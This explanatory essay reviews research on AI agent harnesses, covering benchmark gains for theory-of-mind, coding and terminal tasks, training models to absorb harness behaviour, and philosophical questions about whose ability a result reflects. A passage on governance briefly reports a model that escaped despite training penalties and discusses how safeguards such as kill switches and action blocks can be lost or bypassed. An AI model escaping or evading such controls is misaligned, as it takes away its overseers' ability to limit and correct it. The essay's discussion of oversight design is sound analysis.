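Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write harnesses for a weaker one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want:

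- **BigToM** has two-option questions that depend on whether a character noticed a change.
- **Hi-ToM** has questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the keys are.
- **MMToM-QA** describes what somebody did around the house and offers two goals or beliefs that might explain it.
- **MuMA-ToM** has three-option questions about people's goals and their beliefs about each other's goals.

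Each builder model received 195 of the questions (5%) with their answers, and code for calling GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The builder wrote a harness, tested it on the sample, read the errors and revised it, usually about five times. A person then ran the finished harness on a hidden test of 3,900 questions.

With a plain prompt and no harness, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% over the four benchmarks. In the best of 57 runs, a harness written by GPT-5.5 raised this to 91%. The runs averaged 76%, and all of them beat the plain prompt. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a harness. A harness people designed for such questions brought GPT-5.4-mini to 94%.

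Hardly any of the gain came from making the model think harder. Runs whose harness had GPT-5.4-mini write out its reasoning scored less than one point above the others. The builders mostly took work away from the model. All 57 harnesses enforced a strict answer format, so a right answer in the wrong form no longer counted as an error. In 54 of them, code recognised which benchmark a question came from and routed it to a prompt or program written for that benchmark. Fixed code in 31 could solve some questions without calling the model. Each builder chose its own mix of techniques, so comparisons between techniques show only correlations, but in the 18 runs with the necessary records, accuracy rose with the share of questions that code answered (a correlation of 0.72).

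BigToM shows how far this can go. Suppose Rosa fills a kettle with water, and a colleague replaces the water with vinegar. Does Rosa believe the kettle holds water or vinegar? If the story states whether she saw the swap, a program can answer with a rule like this:

```
if rosa_saw_the_swap: answer = "vinegar"
else:                 answer = "water"
```

The program only has to find the right sentence to set the first value. Code answered about 94% of the BigToM questions in the recorded runs, and GPT-5.5's harnesses got nearly all of them right. On MuMA-ToM, where people talk freely, code answered about 36%.

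The low starting point is also somewhat suspect. GPT-5.4-mini scored 50% on BigToM, the same as guessing, and 41% on MMToM-QA, which is worse than guessing. Without a harness, Google's Gemini-3.5-flash scored 98% on MuMA-ToM but only 49% on BigToM. A model that can follow several people's intentions can presumably work out what Rosa believes, so the plain prompt probably didn't make clear how BigToM's questions were meant to be answered. If so, part of the rise from 49% came from fixing a bad prompt.

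Qian and colleagues pooled the errors of the eight strongest harnesses. On Hi-ToM, accuracy was 99.9% on questions simply about where an object is, and 70.0% on questions with four levels of belief. Deception made the questions harder. On MMToM-QA, accuracy was lowest, down to 68.0%, on questions about a person's likely goal, where the program has to weigh how well each goal explains ambiguous actions. Because the code is fixed, a single mistake in a rule can also lower accuracy by tens of points across a whole benchmark.

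Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for Gemini-3.5-flash. The table gives average accuracy in percent for these matched runs.

| | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With a harness | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | With a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50 | 89 | 49 | 92 |
| Hi-ToM | 57 | 73 | 82 | 77 |
| MMToM-QA | 41 | 70 | 75 | 84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 47 | 71 | 98 | 96 |

The weaker model gained 26 points on average and the stronger one gained 11, almost all of it on BigToM. Where Gemini already did well, the extra rules sometimes caused it to give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly.

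### Repairing a program and writing one

The result for programming is less clear than the results so far, which seem to support the view that harnesses will fade away. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives a model little more than a command line, with OpenCode, a full product with many more parts. It tested ten open-weight models in both harnesses, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek, on three benchmarks.

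SWE-bench Pro tests how well models repair existing programs. OpenCode's lead was about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model and 2.67 with the strongest, or about 18 and 8 extra repairs on 300 tasks. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the oldest very little and the middle ones more, but with the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores were 34.3% and 33.7%, a difference of two tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't operate a complicated harness reliably and a strong model doesn't need one.

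On ProgramBench, the agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, which it can run and observe. OpenCode did not consistently help the weaker models on this benchmark, but it helped the strongest. On the full set of 200 tasks, it raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had gained only two repairs out of 300, from 45.1 to 52.5. Results were similar on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 open-ended tasks, where the bigger harness helped only once models reached a certain strength. All the models ran without long reasoning, so the figures might differ for reasoning models.

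To find out which parts mattered, Hu and colleagues added them to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. These are the changes in the ProgramBench score, in points:

| Added to the simple harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this benchmark | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Automatic shortening of the history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
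| All the parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

A to-do list and a library of written procedures helped a little. General helper agents, with roles such as architect and tester, made the results worse. The useful helpers had narrower jobs: studying how the original program behaves, comparing the new one with it, and reviewing the result before submission. Their designers had to know what kind of work the benchmark requires.

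The complete harness also changed how agents explored. An agent rebuilding jq, a data-processing tool, probed the original program 133 times in the simple harness and passed 25% of the tests. In the complete harness it made 43 probes and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the agent in the simple harness explored too little instead of too much. It started writing after three probes and passed 62% of the tests, while in the complete harness it made 45 probes and passed 75%.

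### Strong models that still depend on the harness

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and stronger models with each of four harnesses on three benchmarks. The table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 each combination solved.

| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
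| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Each task counted once, so a gap of two or three tasks means little. But Claude Opus 5 solved nearly twice as many tasks in OpenHands as in PI, the simplest of the four harnesses, while GPT-6 Astra did best in PI. If the harness no longer mattered for strong models, each of them should solve about the same number of tasks in all four.

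Some of the reasons for this are in the logs. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks hung on a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request with the content missing. A harness seems to help most when it catches the mistakes a particular model tends to make, and stronger models still make mistakes, though different ones.

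General statements about weak and strong models are therefore risky, and the choice of tests can produce either trend. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested five harnesses on four models small enough to run on a home graphics card. A harness that none of the small models could operate made the effect of harness choice appear to grow with size, and tasks that the larger ones already solved made it appear to shrink. Wang and Huang concluded that their results couldn't show whether the effect grows or shrinks. But when they removed a simple rule that blocks repeated calls, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it produced nothing on 8 of 18 tasks.

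### The Bitter Lesson, applied to harnesses

People who expect models to learn to do what harnesses now do often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He also argued that built-in knowledge helps for a while but later hinders progress.

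A practitioner's essay, *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, draws the strongest conclusion from this, predicting that almost all harness code will "dissolve into the next generation of models". Its example is a research assistant built by the engineer Lance Martin. In 2024 models could not call tools reliably, so Martin's program split each report into sections and had separate workers research and write them. The next version could use tools but still wrote the sections in parallel, and they did not fit together. The assistant improved when Martin moved all the writing into a single final step.

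Sutton's essay supports this only in part. It names learning and search as two methods that keep improving with more computation, and one of its main examples is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions. A harness that searches or takes votes fits this pattern. The BigToM rules are the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton expected to lose, but a model wrote them. When Claude Opus 4.7 spent more computation on reasoning while it wrote its harnesses, GPT-5.4-mini's average in them rose from 71% to 86%. A machine can also rewrite such rules overnight for each new model, which makes them less of a burden than rules that took researchers years.

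*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a model can learn through training what a harness would otherwise supply. The researchers first optimized a harness for each of three kinds of work: spreadsheets, everyday apps and chemistry. They then gave the guidance from each harness to a reviewing agent, which checked every action a small model proposed and corrected the bad ones before they ran. After training on the corrected runs, the model worked without the reviewer or the optimized harness.

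| Qwen3.5-9B | Average success |
|---|---|
| Before training, in a minimal harness | 23.3% |
| Before training, in the optimized harness | 41.7% |
| After training, in the minimal harness | 44.3% |

Once a model has learned a harness's method, the harness can worsen its performance. *Training with Harnesses* describes a model that had learned to weigh possible criminal charges against each other. When the researchers reattached the old harness, it supplied similar past cases that often pointed to an obvious but wrong charge. But models don't always learn a harness's method easily. *Harness Annealing* (2026) reports training that removed a harness's support in stages. The gains depended on the model's size and did not always grow as more support was removed. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, small models failed to learn a search that a program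 had done for them.

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for their mixed results that may reconcile much of this evidence. Program repair has been a popular benchmark for years, so companies may have trained their models on that kind of task. If so, training makes parts of the harness unnecessary one kind of task at a time, while people start using stronger models for longer, less clearly defined tasks where new parts are useful. On this reading, most individual pieces of harness code will become unnecessary, as the practitioners expect, but the harness as a whole will not disappear.

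### Parts that make up for weakness and parts that enforce rules

None of these results test whether stronger models need fewer permissions or records. Hu and colleagues left both out of their comparison because, they said, both act as external constraints in any harness. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists governing separately from other harness functions, such as managing the model's input and carrying out its actions. Governing covers permissions, budgets and checks on results.

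Even *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* keeps this part of the harness for agents working in the real world: a short list of allowed tools, limited credentials, a maximum running time, an audit log and a kill switch. But it treats these safeguards as second best. If a model misuses a destructive tool, the essay recommends penalizing that behaviour in training, because every safeguard has "a fixed cleverness budget" and models keep getting cleverer.

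The July break-in at OpenAI supports the worry that external barriers can fail. The proposed remedy is training, but training had already penalised such behaviour in the model that escaped in September. Training only makes violations rarer, which is why Xu and colleagues wanted to keep the system that enforces the rules separate from the model it governs.

In one example from *Harness-Zero*, the optimized harness has a rule that blocks a risky action. During training, the rule becomes a private warning to the reviewing agent, which replaces the action with a safer one, and the small model learns from the replacement. After training, nothing blocks the action any more. Ye and colleagues found that the trained model recovered, on average, 82.3% of the behaviours that the harness had induced and the untrained model lacked. That rate is good for a habit such as checking a spreadsheet before handing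 it in, but too low for a cap on refunds.

Some parts of a harness both make up for a model's mistakes and enforce limits its owner wants. A time limit on commands helps a model that forgets to set one, and it also caps the cost of a run. GPT-6 Astra hardly needs the help, but its owner may still want the cap. When a better model arrives, a part is a candidate for removal if the owner could accept the model doing that part's job correctly almost every time.

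### Whose ability is it?

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a harness that scored 88% in one run by Qian and colleagues, with code answering almost every question. The results list this score under GPT-5.4-mini, which contributed almost nothing. In the best run, which scored 91%, code answered 86% of the questions.

Philosophers have argued about a similar arrangement since John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. The person answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols with symbols, and the answers read like a native speaker's. The person still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The systems reply is that the person is only one part, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person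 could memorise the rule book and leave the room, and would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

We can't use Searle's Chinese room argument to decide which abilities belong to a model and which to its harness. If Searle is right, the network doesn't understand either, since it also runs as a program. The dispute is also about understanding, and nobody in it denies that the room can answer questions in Chinese. The systems reply seems plainly right that this ability belongs to the whole system, because neither the person nor the book could answer alone.

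Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address that another visitor would remember. They argued that a process we would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when it happens outside. The notebook qualifies because Otto always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts it automatically. By that standard, notes that a harness places in every input have a good claim to be part of the system's memory, and a better one than an archive that the model seldom searches.

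Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work that connecting a tool to a thinker does not make the tool part of the thinking, just as a mathematician's pencil doesn't do mathematics. They also argued that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, while thoughts have meaning of their own. The first argument applies well to AI models, since a model that sends a multiplication to Python has not multiplied. The second is less useful here, because it is just as doubtful whether the numbers inside a network have meaning of their own.

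In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) asks what we can conclude from a given success, not where thinking takes place. Two systems could have the same correct map of six places and the same program for finding routes, so they would give identical answers to every question about the map. If both then received reports about which of the 15 possible links exist in another town, one might draw a new map while the other kept using the old one. No number of questions about the first town could have revealed this difference.

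Wu also separates three things that an outside resource may do. It may provide a finished result, keep a result that the model produced, or carry out part of the inference. A drop in the score when somebody removes the resource does not show which of these it was doing. Earlier examples fit the distinction well:

| Resource outside the model | What it does | What the model still does |
|---|---|---|
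| The hospital's file with the causal graph | Provides a finished result | Turns a question into a command for the calculator |
| The saved position in the Tower of Hanoi | Keeps what the model produced | Works out the next move and the new position |
| The search through the street map | Carries out part of the inference | Looks up single streets |

On BigToM, GPT-5.4-mini's system was a map user, while GPT-5.5, with a coding environment and a sample of answers, was the mapmaker. GPT-5.4-mini could also make maps to some extent. When Qian and colleagues let it write a harness for itself, its average rose from 49% to between 66% and 71%. The weights were the same, so its score with the plain prompt had understated what it could do with time, examples and a way to run code. Wu therefore thinks every claim about an ability should specify who or what has it, and with which inputs and resources.

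Giving a model many attempts at the same task can show whether a harness lets it solve new tasks or makes it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had a small open-weight model name the criminal charges in 100 legal cases, with 64 attempts at each. An optimized harness raised the success rate per attempt by 25 percentage points. The number of cases solved at least once rose only from 53 to 56, so most of the gain came from cases the model could already solve sometimes.

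The harness could help more on questions that required searching. A simple harness repeated the question as its second search, and in 128 attempts it never found the page about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The optimized harness searched for a name found in the first step, and the model answered correctly 122 times. The model could use the missing fact as soon as the harness gave it access. Kim and colleagues had optimized the legal harness on three sets of classification tasks. On three new sets, it solved fewer tasks within 64 attempts than the simple harness did.

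In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score models on ten abilities drawn from psychologists' theories of human intelligence. They worry that a harness can hide a missing ability, and warn of "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for the ability a model lacks. For example, a very long input can substitute for long-term memory, and a search tool can compensate for unreliable recall. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, although products built on such models routinely seem to remember their users.

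The warning is fair when somebody presents the system's performance as evidence about the model, but a rule that outside help never counts would go too far. As Wu points out, a model that fails after losing its memory store may still have the ability and only lack something it needs to use it. Whether a workaround is good enough depends on the task. Rereading a customer's whole history before each reply works for a month of messages but becomes slow and expensive after ten years.

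A shop that only wants correct refunds can credit the whole system for them. It needs to know how much the model and the rules each contribute when it replaces the model but keeps the rules, or when it starts selling bicycles and the rules were written for kettles.
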